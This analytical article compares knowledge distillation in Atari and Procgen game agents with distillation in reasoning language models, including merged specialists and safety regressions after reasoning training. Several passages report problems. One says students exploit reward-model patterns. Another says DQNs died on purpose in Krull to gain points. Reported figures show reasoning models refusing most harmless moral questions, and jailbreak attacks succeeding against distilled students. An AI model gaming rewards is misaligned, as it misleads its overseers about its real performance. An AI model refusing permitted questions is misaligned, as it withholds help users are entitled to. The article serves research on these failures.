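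In a simple example, a file is equally likely to be on server A or server B. The correct server delivers it on half of all requests and otherwise times out, while the wrong server always times out. The teacher knows where the file is and keeps requesting it from that server until it arrives, so the recordings, which contain only the requests and replies, never show a switch between servers.

A student that predicts these recordings perfectly picks one of the two servers at random and then repeats its choice, so if it picks the wrong one, it keeps asking forever. In the recordings, the first request is evidence of where the file is, because the teacher knew the location. The student treats its own first request as the same evidence, even though it was a guess. *Shaking the foundations* calls this a delusion. More recordings wouldn't help, because the student already predicts them as well as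 possible without knowing the location.

The student should learn only from the reply. After one timeout from server A,

$$P(\text{A} \mid \text{timeout}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12}{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1} = \frac13$$

so it should try server B. *Shaking the foundations* expresses this by treating the agent's actions as interventions, which carry no information about hidden facts except through their effects. To train such an agent, the teacher must supply the action it would have taken at each point, while the observations remain those that really occurred. Labels of the kind that DAgger collects do this. If the student asks server A and gets a timeout, the teacher will name server B in two cases out of three. The student learns to switch with that probability and will eventually find the file.

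This problem doesn't arise if the teacher and student see the same things, and *Shaking the foundations* acknowledges that many domains may be little affected. Rusu's teachers and students saw the same frames, and R1 read the same kind of prompt as its students. The risk arises when the teacher has the solution, a private log or a tool that the student lacks. Cetin's reward includes a KL penalty meant to limit this risk.

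A milder form of the same problem may arise when the teacher relies on knowledge in its weights that the student lacks. If the teacher confidently states a drug's effects from memory, a student that doesn't know them can learn to sound confident without learning the facts. It can then make up effects and reason from them as if they were true. This could explain some of the factual errors in the medical student model's explanations.

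### When language agents resemble game agents

| | Atari game | Single written answer | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the next situation | The game's response to a move | The token just written | The agent's text and the environment's reply |
| Typical length | Up to 27,000 decisions in a 30-minute test | About 5,000 tokens | 15 to 30 turns in Wang's tasks, each with its own reasoning |
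| Repairing a mistake | Often possible, but a lost life is gone | Usually possible by writing more | Depends on the action |
| Information | The same frames for teacher and student | Usually the same prompt | The teacher may know more |

How closely a language model resembles a game agent depends mainly on u, the amount by which one wrong action worsens the result when a competent teacher takes over afterwards. Having many steps doesn't by itself make the two alike, because a written answer can contain thousands of tokens and remain easy to correct, while an agent may do lasting damage in its second turn. Once a model's actions have effects that later text can't undo, the evidence from games in favour of student-driven data becomes relevant, and so does the worst case for compounding error.

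Even then, a language-model teacher may never have encountered the history that a weak student creates, and its scores there can harm the student's training. Czarnecki's teachers, by contrast, had explored their small environments during their own training, and Ross's theory judges the student against the teacher's action in every situation the student reaches. This difference favours starting with teacher recordings and short tasks before letting the student act for longer.

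Agents that use tools also differ in how easily they can undo their actions. A coding agent that works on a copy of a project can restore the previous version, so it is still fairly close to a model writing an answer. An agent that has paid for the wrong item or deleted the only copy of a file has to continue from the result of its mistake, like a player who has lost a life.

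## Closed games and open-ended tasks

An Atari game gives the player at most 18 actions, ends every episode with a score, and produces every situation from the same fixed rules and graphics. A language model also chooses from a fixed set of actions, its vocabulary, but a string of tokens can be a proof, a poem or a command that deletes a file. Whether the model also has a reliable score and a known set of situations depends on the task.

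### Scores outside games

Mathematics and coding tasks can still be scored. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a Xiaomi model with 309 billion parameters. Its coding agents earned reward by passing unit tests, and on other checkable problems, programs and a language-model judge compared its answers with known solutions. *GLM-5* (2026) describes another large model trained with pass-or-fail rewards for mathematics, science, code and reasoning with tools. These checks are less dependable than a game's score, because a judge model can be wrong and unit tests cover only the cases that someone wrote down. The situations are also far more varied than in a game. MiMo's agents trained on about 320,000 tasks, and a user can still bring a bug unlike any of them.

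General assistance has no such score, so developers must build a substitute. GLM-5's developers combined three kinds of reward. Fixed rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. A trained reward model gives steady scores, but the student may learn to exploit superficial patterns that the reward model scores highly. A language model acting as judge is harder to exploit, but its scores vary more. The developers also added responses by human experts, because training only on model-written text tended to make the answers verbose and formulaic.

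| | Atari game | Mathematics and coding | General assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | At most 18 moves | Tokens, sometimes with tools | Tokens, sometimes with tools |
| Score | Computed by the game | Answer keys and unit tests, sometimes a judge model | Rules, reward models and judge models |
| Situations | One set of rules and graphics | Any problem of that type | Anything a user writes |

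### Ten games in one network

Rusu and colleagues extended their single-game method to combine ten teachers in one student four times the size of a teacher. The games shared the convolutional layers, which process the image, and one large fully connected layer. Above these, each game had its own small network ending in an output layer, and these networks together held about 29% of the weights. A label naming the game selected the right network, in testing as well as in training. The teachers took turns adding play to separate buffers, and each training batch came from one randomly chosen game, so every game had about the same share of the updates.

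The table compares this student with the smallest single-game students. The figures are percentages of the teacher's score.

| Game | Ten-game student | Smallest single-game student |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 154.7 | 137.4 |
| Q*bert | 132.9 | 107.9 |
| Enduro | 128.9 | 117.1 |
| Riverraid | 106.4 | 84.1 |
| Freeway | 102.9 | 103.5 |
| Pong | 99.6 | 96.9 |
| Ms. Pacman | 89.3 | 96.2 |
| Breakout | 71.1 | 78.6 |
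| Beamrider | 55.2 | 75.2 |
| Space Invaders | 31.8 | 20.9 |
| Geometric mean | 89.3 | 83.9 |

Space Invaders accounts for the whole shortfall in the ten-game student's average, since the other nine games have a geometric mean of 100%.

Breakout, Beamrider and Space Invaders have the lowest scores in both columns, although each small student learned only one game. The teachers' policies for these games are probably hard to fit into a limited network, whether or not it also learns other games. But sharing a network also hurt performance on Beamrider, where the ten-game student did worse than a network with a hundredth of its parameters that learned Beamrider alone. A lack of data can't explain this, because the ten-game student had about seven times as much play per game.

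Distillation produced much better multi-game agents than reinforcement learning did. A single DQN trained directly on three games reached 83.5% of the single-game scores, while a student with the same architecture that learned from three teachers reached 116.9%. In preliminary experiments with ten games, a joint DQN did no better than chance on most of them. Rusu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to interference between the policies, differences in reward scale and the instability of Q-learning. *Distral*, a paper on agents that learn several tasks at once, likewise describes how gradients from different tasks conflict and one task's rewards can dominate. Distillation reduces the reward-scale problem because the softmax turns every teacher's values into probabilities.

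### Transfer to new games

*Actor-Mimic* (Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov, 2015) trained one student on eight games, using a network no larger than a single teacher. The games shared one output layer with 18 actions, and the researchers blocked any that were invalid in the current game. Apart from some random moves, the student chose the moves during training because this worked better than following the teachers. This makes *Actor-Mimic* an early case of on-policy distillation.

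The student's average score was at least 59% of the teacher's in seven of the games, but only 28% in Seaquest. The Seaquest teacher played poorly, and Parisotto and colleagues suggest that a weak teacher may be hard to copy. However, Rusu's ten-game student beat its teacher by a wider margin on Seaquest than on any other game, so the game alone can't explain the low score.

They then tested whether skills from old games help with new ones. They trained larger students on 13 games, removed the output layer, and used the remaining weights as the starting point for a DQN on a new game. The table gives average scores after 5 and 10 million frames of training on the new game.

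| New game | Random start, 5 million | Distilled start, 5 million | Random start, 10 million | Distilled start, 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 203 | 309 | 259 | 311 |
| Video Pinball | 10,383 | 57,114 | 11,893 | 123,337 |
| Star Gunner | 1,508 | 4,000 | 45,322 | 53,642 |
| Krull | 6,754 | 7,277 | 6,005 | 7,835 |
| Road Runner | 26,639 | 23,391 | 31,647 | 31,416 |
| Gopher | 1,820 | 1,029 | 1,539 | 1,142 |
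| Robotank | 21.1 | 16.9 | 34.0 | 23.0 |

The distilled weights clearly helped in the first three games. Breakout and Video Pinball both involve keeping a ball in play, as does Pong, one of the 13 source games. Starting from the distilled weights slowed learning in Robotank, the only first-person 3D game. A second version of the student also learned to predict its teachers' internal activations. This raised the Star Gunner score at 5 million frames to 36,070 but lowered the Breakout score to 173.

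Even where transfer worked, the network needed a new output layer and millions of frames of reinforcement learning. Distillation gave it useful features but no policy for the new game. A language model can attempt a new task without these changes because every task uses the same vocabulary.

### Several specialists in one language model

Developers of large language models face a similar problem when they combine specialists. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes a "see-saw" effect, in which training that improves one skill makes others worse. To avoid this, MiMo's developers used on-policy distillation to merge specialist teachers for areas such as search, coding, mathematics and safety. The teacher for the domain of prompt x, written $\pi_{d(x)}$, scores the student's tokens:

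$$\hat A_t = \ln\frac{\pi_{d(x)}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \alpha\,\hat A_{\text{outcome}}$$

The first term is the same token score as in on-policy distillation with a single teacher. The second term, weighted by α, is based on a reward for the finished answer, so the student can also learn from success its teacher didn't predict.

| Benchmark | Student before merging | Best teacher | Student after merging |
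|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 84.9 | 84.9 | 84.3 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The merged student beat the best teacher on eight of the twelve benchmarks in the full comparison. However, it closed only about a third of the gap in web search and lost 3.9 points in creative writing, where the best available teacher was the student's own earlier version. These results contradict the report's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's peak performance in every domain.

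GLM-5's developers used distillation to restore skills within a single model. They trained it by reinforcement learning in successive stages, for reasoning, agentic tasks and general assistance, and later stages can erode skills learned in earlier ones. They then ran a final round of on-policy distillation, using checkpoints from the ends of earlier stages as teachers and drawing prompts from those stages' training sets. *GLM-5* doesn't give scores from before and after this round, so it provides little evidence of how much skill the model recovered. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), a later MiMo model includes a frozen copy of the student among its teachers to limit this kind of drift.

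Language tasks share vocabulary and general knowledge, far more than the Atari games in Rusu's experiments, which had little in common visually. When GLM-5's developers trained it on mathematics, science, code and tool use together, scores rose steadily in all four areas, whereas the joint DQN failed on ten games. MiMo's developers also report that reinforcement learning on coding tasks improved mathematics and general reasoning.

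Merging can still go wrong because of how training is divided among the teachers. *Open-MOPD* (2026) examined three specialists in a setting where every prompt reached the right teacher. The skills still became unbalanced because some domains produced more tokens, some produced larger rewards, and rewards went out of date when several updates reused the same text. Correcting all three problems reduced the gap in combined performance from 3.50 points to 0.31. Rusu's procedure largely avoided these problems by drawing batches evenly from the games, putting the targets on a common scale, and using teacher outputs that didn't depend on the student's current policy.

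A single prompt can also involve several tasks, while a frame from Pong belongs only to Pong. For example, a request for a program that spreads across a company's network concerns both coding and safety. A coding teacher might favour writing the program, while a safety teacher would favour refusing. *Micius-Flash* (2026) merges four specialists and scores each response using only the teacher for its task category. If this request were categorized as coding, the safety teacher would have no effect on the score. The finished model receives no category label, so it has to detect the conflict from the prompt, whereas Rusu's student was always given the identity of the game.

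### What a score can certify

A game's score defines the task, so if a student earns as many points as its teacher from a fair sample of starting positions, there is little else to check. But the score doesn't guarantee that the student plays as the game's designers intended. In Krull, a player is supposed to complete a series of minigames. Parisotto and colleagues found that their DQNs deliberately died in the opening minigame, ran to another set in a spider's web, and jumped in a corner there until the spider caught them, because this earned far more points. A student that copied this strategy would pass a test based on score.

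A reasoning benchmark is much weaker evidence of a student's overall behavior than a game score, because it covers only one kind of prompt. Training on mathematics traces changes the same weights that determine how a model responds to a request for someone's private data, but a mathematics score doesn't measure that response. The Atari equivalent would be to train the ten-game student further on Pong and then report only its Pong score. Published results for language models often have this gap. MiMo's developers trained a specialist for safety, but their comparison of the merged student with its teachers includes no safety benchmark.

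### Refusal and trustworthiness after reasoning training

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the behaviour that reasoning benchmarks leave out. The researchers matched each of ten reasoning models with one of five instruction-tuned baselines, which developers had trained to follow requests and refuse harmful ones. Three of the reasoning models came from supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, three came from reinforcement learning, and four were students that DeepSeek distilled from R1. All had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers judged only the final answers. The figures below are percentages averaged over the models in each group.

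| Measure | Instruction-tuned | Fine-tuned on traces | Reinforcement learning | DeepSeek's students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Correct answers to short moral questions | 59.1 | 25.7 | 53.3 | 52.5 |
| Refusals on those moral questions | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |
| Refusals on news from after training | 24.5 | 77.4 | 16.7 | 8.2 |
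| Private data leaked after examples of refusal | 22.4 | 82.7 | – | 5.1 |

A model should answer the moral questions, which are harmless, but it should often decline the questions about recent news, because the events happened after its training data ended. DeepSeek's students got worse at both, refusing more of the harmless questions and fewer of those they couldn't answer. On prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, 80% of attacks failed against the instruction-tuned models and 20% failed against the distilled ones. The distilled students did protect private data better than the baselines, even when earlier examples in the prompt encouraged leaks.

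The models fine-tuned on traces refused most often. They refused 74% of questions about 2023 news, which they could have known about, but still leaked private data in most cases, so greater caution alone doesn't explain the refusals.

The paper's main chart shows declines in all six areas, but it combines results from models trained in different ways. The safety result comes from DeepSeek's students, the stereotyping result from the reinforcement-learning models, and the other four from the models fine-tuned on traces. The privacy score falls from 77.6% to 17.3% in the chart, but rises to 94.9% for DeepSeek's students.

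Kini and colleagues suggest that these regressions follow from behavioural drift, which they measure as the KL divergence between a reasoning model and its instruction-tuned baseline. The 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on traces drifted furthest, which fits the poor results of its group. But drift doesn't consistently predict harm. On toxicity prompts with neutral instructions, the divergence was 346 for a reinforcement-learning model and 357 for a distilled one, but average toxicity rose by 13.7 points in the reinforcement-learning group and 2.6 in the distilled group. The divergence of a whole response also tends to grow with its length, so long reasoning traces can raise it even when each token changes little. Kini and colleagues describe their drift analysis as diagnostic rather than causal.

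### How far the comparison isolates distillation

Despite their different labels, two of the three routes are trace distillation from versions of the same teacher. The models in the fine-tuning group are from the s1.1 series, which learned from 1,000 reasoning samples generated by DeepSeek-R1, according to *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025). Refusal rates on the moral questions still differ greatly between the two routes, at 82.7% and 32.0%. The quantity and variety of the data may explain some of this, because DeepSeek's students had 800 times as many samples, including general tasks that could help preserve ordinary behaviour.

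A more serious problem is that Kini's comparison doesn't measure the same models before and after distillation. According to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), the four DeepSeek students in the comparison started from Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B and 7B, Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, none of them instruction-tuned. They had never received the safety training that Kini's baselines had, so the difference between 80% and 20% doesn't show that distillation made them less safe. The students also learned from traces that DeepSeek had generated before it added harmlessness rewards to R1's training.

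The groups also differ in model size, since the largest reinforcement-learning model has 4 billion parameters and the other two groups each include one with 14 billion. A cleaner experiment would train separate copies of one instruction-tuned model on reasoning traces, on ordinary worked solutions and by reinforcement learning, and measure refusal before and after each. Training another copy on traces mixed with examples of appropriate refusal would test whether the damage comes from the traces themselves or from the lack of such examples.

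Other studies support the concern about safety but don't settle the cause. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that simple distillation for reasoning generally weakens safety. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that for some prompts, the first sentence of a trace by DeepSeek's distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model could determine whether it refused, but in GPT-OSS-20B the decision developed gradually over the trace. The paper suggests that distillation may contribute to this difference, because a student can copy the form of deliberation without its full function. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of distillation either.

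Training on safety traces from another model can repair some of the damage but may weaken reasoning. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen student gained 25.3% in safety after training on data from Qwen3-8B, but its reasoning performance fell. *ThinkSafe* instead has the student generate its own safety examples, using an instruction that steers it towards refusal, and reports that this preserves its core reasoning ability.

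## What carries over about robustness

A student that matches its teacher on familiar tasks may still fail when conditions change. Noise on a game screen or spelling mistakes in a prompt may disturb the input, the level or problem may be new, or an adversary may choose the input to make the student fail. A model that handles one of these changes won't necessarily handle the others.

In several experiments with game agents, students coped with noise and new levels better than their teachers did. The usual explanation is based on how the teachers learned, so whether it applies to language models depends on how their teachers and students learned.

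### Why a fresh copy can be steadier than its teacher

A DQN improves its estimates of future reward by temporal-difference learning, which corrects one estimate by comparing it with the next. If V(s) is the estimate for situation s, r the reward the agent then receives and s′ the situation that follows, the agent moves V(s) by a fraction of

$$r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

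Suppose γ is 0.99 and every estimate is one point too high. V(s) and V(s′) are wrong by the same amount, so the comparison shows a discrepancy of only 0.01. If the estimates instead alternate between one point too high and one point too low from each situation to the next, the discrepancy is 1.99. The agent therefore corrects errors much faster when they jump between successive situations than when they are smooth.

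Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, work this out for an agent with a fixed policy and a separate estimate for every situation. They split the error into patterns, each of which shrinks at its own rate:

$$e_i(t) = e_i(0)\,e^{-(1-\gamma\lambda_i)t}$$

Here t is training time, and λ is 1 for an error that is the same everywhere and −1 for one that alternates. If an agent instead learned directly from the total reward it eventually collects, every error pattern would shrink at the same rate.

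| Error remaining | Temporal differences, t = 1 | Temporal differences, t = 100 | Total reward, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same everywhere (λ = 1) | 99.0% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| Alternating (λ = −1) | 13.7% | About 0% | 36.8% |

A neural network has to store all these estimates in shared weights. Early in training, its targets vary sharply between similar situations, and it fits them by learning to treat those situations separately. Lyle and colleagues also derive that training in steps of finite size has the side effect of discouraging an update in one situation from changing predictions elsewhere. The network has therefore already learned to memorize by the time the estimates reflect the broad structure of the game.

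To check this, the researchers made one training update on a single situation and recorded how the network's predictions changed in others. In Atari games with frequent rewards, trained DQNs behaved much like lookup tables: an update on one situation changed their predictions in others less than it did in a random network. DQNs trained without any reward, which have smooth targets, did not become like lookup tables.

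A fresh network trained on the finished agent's outputs is never trained on the early targets, so nothing pushes it to memorize. Memorizing may even have protected the teacher, because temporal-difference learning can become unstable when an update for one situation also changes the estimates used as its targets. The student doesn't need that protection because its targets are fixed.

### Noise, new levels and old features

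Lyle and colleagues tested fresh student networks in four Atari games by adding random noise to the screen and checking whether each network still chose the same action. The students changed their action less often than their DQN teachers did. Students that copied only the teacher's chosen action were more consistent than those that copied its values, and they matched or nearly matched the teacher's score in three of the four games. The test did not measure scores under noise, though, and a network can be consistent without playing well, for example by always choosing the same action.

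The test on new levels used Procgen, a set of 16 games with program-generated layouts. The teachers trained on ten levels of each game, and the students learned from the teachers' recorded play. On levels that neither had seen, the students did clearly better than their teachers in Bigfish, Bossfight, Caveflyer, Chaser and Climber. The students' gap between training and test scores was no larger than their teachers' throughout.

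The explanation fits the Procgen teachers less well than it fits a DQN. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly and uses temporal differences only for a separate estimate of future reward. But the policy and the estimate shared most of a network, so jagged targets could still have affected the policy. Lyle and colleagues attribute the students' improvement to both the absence of temporal-difference updates and the fixed targets, and their experiment doesn't separate the two.

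Fixed targets can help on their own, according to an image-recognition experiment by Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, for 2,500 passes over the data. During the first 1,000 passes, they either withheld part of the data or mislabelled some of the pictures, and gradually corrected this. The remaining 1,500 passes used the full, correct data. The network ended with almost the same training accuracy as one trained normally, but its accuracy on new pictures was considerably lower and didn't recover.

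The researchers then trained a new student to reproduce this network's answers on the training pictures, without the true labels. On new pictures, the student was as accurate as a normally trained network would have been. The teacher's answers were good, and only its learned representation of pictures was poor. The experiment did not involve temporal-difference learning, so a similar benefit could in principle occur with any teacher whose training data changed over time.

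Igl and colleagues propose that networks reuse old features, the aspects of an input they have learned to respond to, even when better ones are available. They tested this by training networks first on altered data and then on correct data. Features from the first phase did little harm when they were almost useless for the real task, supporting only about 30% accuracy. Features that supported around 60% accuracy did the most damage, because they were useful enough for the networks to keep but did not generalize well.

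ITER applies the idea to games by periodically distilling a PPO agent into a fresh network and then continuing reinforcement learning with the copy. On six Procgen games with 500 training levels each, ITER raised the average score on new levels. In Climber it did so without raising the training score, as one would expect if only the representation had improved. But ITER's students also learned from reward while they copied the teacher, and they did worse without that reward, so the result doesn't measure the effect of distillation alone.

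### Several students and more varied recordings

A student can beat its teacher on new levels because it copies the teacher only on the training levels. Elsewhere it has to fill the gaps itself, and it may do this better than the teacher did. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, asked how to make it fill them well. They prove a bound for tasks in which the new situations are transformed versions of the training ones, such as rotations. With high probability, the student's shortfall from the best possible policy is at most

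$$c\left(\kappa\,C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

N is the number of students. They start from different random weights, and their outputs are averaged. κ measures how far a new situation can be from the nearest transformation in the training data. The other constants depend on the environment, the networks and the data. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks and a teacher that is optimal on the training tasks, though it may be arbitrarily bad elsewhere.

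One test used a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target. The shoulder could be anywhere on a circle around the target, but the training data covered only a few evenly spaced positions. For rotations in a plane, κ is twice the sine of half the largest angle between any possible shoulder position and the nearest training position.

| Training positions | Largest angle to one of them | κ | Reward at new positions |
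|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90° | 1.41 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 45° | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 22.5° | 0.39 | 1.11 |

All three students earned about 1.17 at the positions they had trained on, so the differences did not show in their training scores. Averaging several students also helped, and with four training positions it raised the reward at new positions from 0.78 for one student to 0.86 for ten and 0.98 for a hundred.

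More varied data helped even when it came from the same training tasks. In a version where the arm's starting pose also varied, the researchers added recordings that began from other poses. The reward in new tasks rose from 0.39 to 0.48 with poses chosen by rotation and to 0.49 with poses chosen at random. The random poses don't satisfy the symmetry that the proof requires, so variety seems to help even without it.

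The last test used Four Rooms, a small maze with no obvious symmetry. The teacher, a PPO agent, scored 0.92 in training mazes and 0.74 in new ones. A group of ten students learned from recordings that began in places an exploring agent had reached, and scored significantly higher than the teacher in new mazes. Collecting these recordings took about 12% as many environment steps as training the teacher.

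Weltevrede and colleagues also trained students on a mixture of the teacher's play and the exploring agent's. The added variety in situations was useful only with good labels. Students did well when the teacher labelled every situation with its own action probabilities, but badly when they copied the recorded actions, because half of those came from the exploring agent, which was not trying to reach the goal.

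### Which premises hold for language models

The game results depend on four features of the training, and language models share only some of them.

| Premise | Fresh students of game agents | Students trained on reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher learned by temporal differences | Yes for DQNs, partly for PPO agents | Not for R1 |
| The student starts from random weights | Yes | No |
| The targets stay fixed | Yes | Yes |
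| The data covers many situations | Depends on the recordings | Many problems, but mostly successful attempts |

R1's reinforcement learning used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no learned estimate of future reward. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, and each answer receives a score based on how its reward compares with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

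If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, the correct ones score 1.73 and the others −0.58. These scores come from finished answers rather than a comparison of two guesses, so the jagged early targets that Lyle and colleagues describe don't arise. Some developers use PPO for language models, which could bring back a weaker version of the problem.

Igl and colleagues list three ways a teacher's training can change over time: the agent reaches new situations as it improves, the true value of each situation changes with the policy, and the value estimates themselves change. Only the last comes from temporal differences, so the other two can still occur without them. R1's answers changed throughout its training, so it may have kept some poor early features that a fresh student could avoid.

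But its students started from pretrained weights, and the experiment on old features suggests why this matters. A pretrained model already has features that are useful for mathematics, so fine-tuning will probably keep most of them. The student benefits if those features generalize well, but if they are only fairly good, it may keep them instead of learning better ones. Good features are more likely here because pretraining data is much broader than the reduced or mislabelled pictures that Igl and colleagues used. Pretrained students therefore lack the safeguard that game students get from random weights, but they may need it less. A developer who wants it anyway can distil into random or partly damaged weights, as in Unlearn-and-Distill, though this takes much more compute.

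The premise that holds best for language models is that the targets stay fixed. A set of reasoning traces doesn't change while the student learns from it. In on-policy distillation, the teacher's weights also stay fixed, but the student's text changes during training, and so do the contexts in which the teacher scores it.

The data is harder to compare. DeepSeek's 800,000 samples cover far more problems than a set of Procgen levels. But Weltevrede's varied recordings also included situations the teacher wouldn't normally reach, and filtering reasoning traces for correct answers removes many of these. A successful trace can still contain a mistake and its correction, which provides some of the same variety.

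Averaging many students is less attractive for language models. Running ten models takes ten times as much compute as running one, and students that start from the same pretrained weights probably differ less than students that start from different random weights.

### Attacks on students

An adversary looks for the inputs on which a model fails, so performing well under random noise is weak evidence that the model can withstand an attack. Changes to the screen too small for a person to notice can ruin a game agent's play.

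Qu, Ong and colleagues (2020), in *Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained Atari students to withstand such changes without exposing them to attacks during training. The teachers used Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, and each student learned from about 90,000 recorded situations. The loss has two parts. The first raises the probability of the teacher's action and spreads the rest evenly over the other actions, which widens the gap between the teacher's action and the next most likely one. For example, if the teacher's action has a probability of 0.6 and a single alternative has the other 0.4, the gap is 0.2. Splitting the 0.4 evenly between two alternatives increases the gap to 0.4. The second part makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the input.

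The table compares these students with an ordinary DQN from earlier work. The attacker could change each pixel's brightness by at most 1/255 of its range.

| Game | DQN, no attack | DQN, attacked | Student, no attack | Student, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 1,308 | 564 | 1,617 | 1,621 |
| Boxing | 70.9 | 4.8 | 74.2 | 81.9 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 0.0 | 33.9 | 34.0 |
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 20.7 | 21.0 |
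| Road Runner | 45,534 | 0 | 29,252 | 32,076 |

Attacks also reduced the scores of the students' own teachers to nearly zero in Freeway and Road Runner and to the minimum in Pong. The students gave up some performance for their robustness, scoring below their teachers in Boxing and Road Runner when nobody was attacking.

These results don't show that distillation itself protects a student. The main comparison has no student trained with an ordinary distillation loss, and the special loss removes the near-ties that soft targets preserve. When two moves are nearly tied, a small disturbance can easily switch the student's choice, although switching between two good moves does little harm.

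The attacks may also have been too weak a test. All of them used the network's sensitivity to its input to select which pixels to change, and the special loss deliberately reduces that sensitivity. Some of the students' apparent robustness may therefore come from hiding the information these attacks need. Qu and colleagues argue that the larger lead for the teacher's action reduces this concern. In image recognition, however, an earlier defence called defensive distillation appeared to work because it hid this kind of information, and later attacks broke it.

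That history comes from *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019), which tested how ordinary distillation affects a classifier's robustness. Some of the teachers had undergone adversarial training, meaning they were trained on pictures altered to fool them. The students were trained only on clean pictures. The figures are percentages of CIFAR-10 pictures classified correctly.

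| Teacher | Teacher, clean | Teacher, attacked | Student, clean | Student, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8 | 0.0 | 94.9 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 76.5 | 44.5 | 76.1 | 40.1 |
| Adversarial training, larger network | 84.4 | 45.8 | 92.5 | 5.5 |
| TRADES, larger network | 84.9 | 56.6 | 85.6 | 21.7 |

(TRADES is a variant of adversarial training. The students of the larger networks were much smaller than their teachers.)

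The student of the ordinary teacher was just as vulnerable as its teacher. Distillation didn't remove the weakness, but it may not have created or transmitted it either, because a network trained on clean images without a teacher usually has it too.

A robust teacher sometimes passed on most of its robustness and sometimes very little. The student in the third row was more accurate than its teacher on clean images but kept almost none of the teacher's robustness, so it can't have copied the teacher's way of classifying very closely. On a harder dataset with 100 classes, robustness fell from 28.4% in the teacher to 1.3% in the student.

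Goldblum and colleagues got much better results by changing the training inputs. They showed the student an attacked picture and trained it to give the teacher's answer for the clean one. Using the robust teacher that scored 44.5% under attack, this method produced a small student that scored 50.2%, compared with 38.2% after ordinary distillation. Both their result and Qu's indicate that the student's training has to include resistance to attack as a goal.

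The same reasoning applies to language models, although the attacks are different. A mathematics trace doesn't show the student how its teacher responds to a hostile prompt, so even a well-defended teacher may pass on little protection. Kini's study of DeepSeek's students doesn't test this because it didn't include their teacher. A test would give the same disturbed and hostile prompts to a teacher, its student and the model the student started from.

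### Fine-tuning against reinforcement learning on new problems

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu and colleagues argued that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) mostly helps on tasks like those in the training data, while the gains from reinforcement learning (RL) extend to other tasks. If this is true in general, trace distillation would pass on a teacher's skill at familiar problems but lose much of the teacher's robustness to new ones.

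*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replies that such comparisons usually give fine-tuning far less data. In the paper's experiments, reinforcement learning generated eight attempts at every problem, while the usual fine-tuning set contained one correct solution per problem.

One study used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, then tested it on five mathematics benchmarks and twelve others covering areas such as planning, science and language understanding. The average mathematics score rose from 42.7 to 50.9, and the average on the other tasks rose from 33.8 to 43.8. The study then fine-tuned copies of the original model on about 15,000 solutions from a larger model (Qwen3-14B), the reinforcement-trained model, or a mixture of the two.

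| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | ACPBench (planning) | BBH (mixed reasoning) | MMLU-Pro (academic questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 23.3 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 74.8 | 50.1 | 42.9 | 45.7 |
| Solutions from the reinforcement-trained model | 74.8 | 58.0 | 33.8 | 19.4 |
| 70% from that model, 30% from Qwen3-14B | 76.2 | 53.4 | 37.3 | 21.3 |
| Solutions from Qwen3-14B | 75.0 | 45.3 | 42.1 | 1.1 |

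Fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning in mathematics, but its average on the other tasks was lower whichever solutions it used. MMLU-Pro questions are multiple choice with up to ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. A model that scores 1.1% is probably not giving its answers in the form that the scoring program requires. Some of the apparent failure to generalize may therefore come from badly formatted answers, which matter to a user but are a different problem from weak reasoning.

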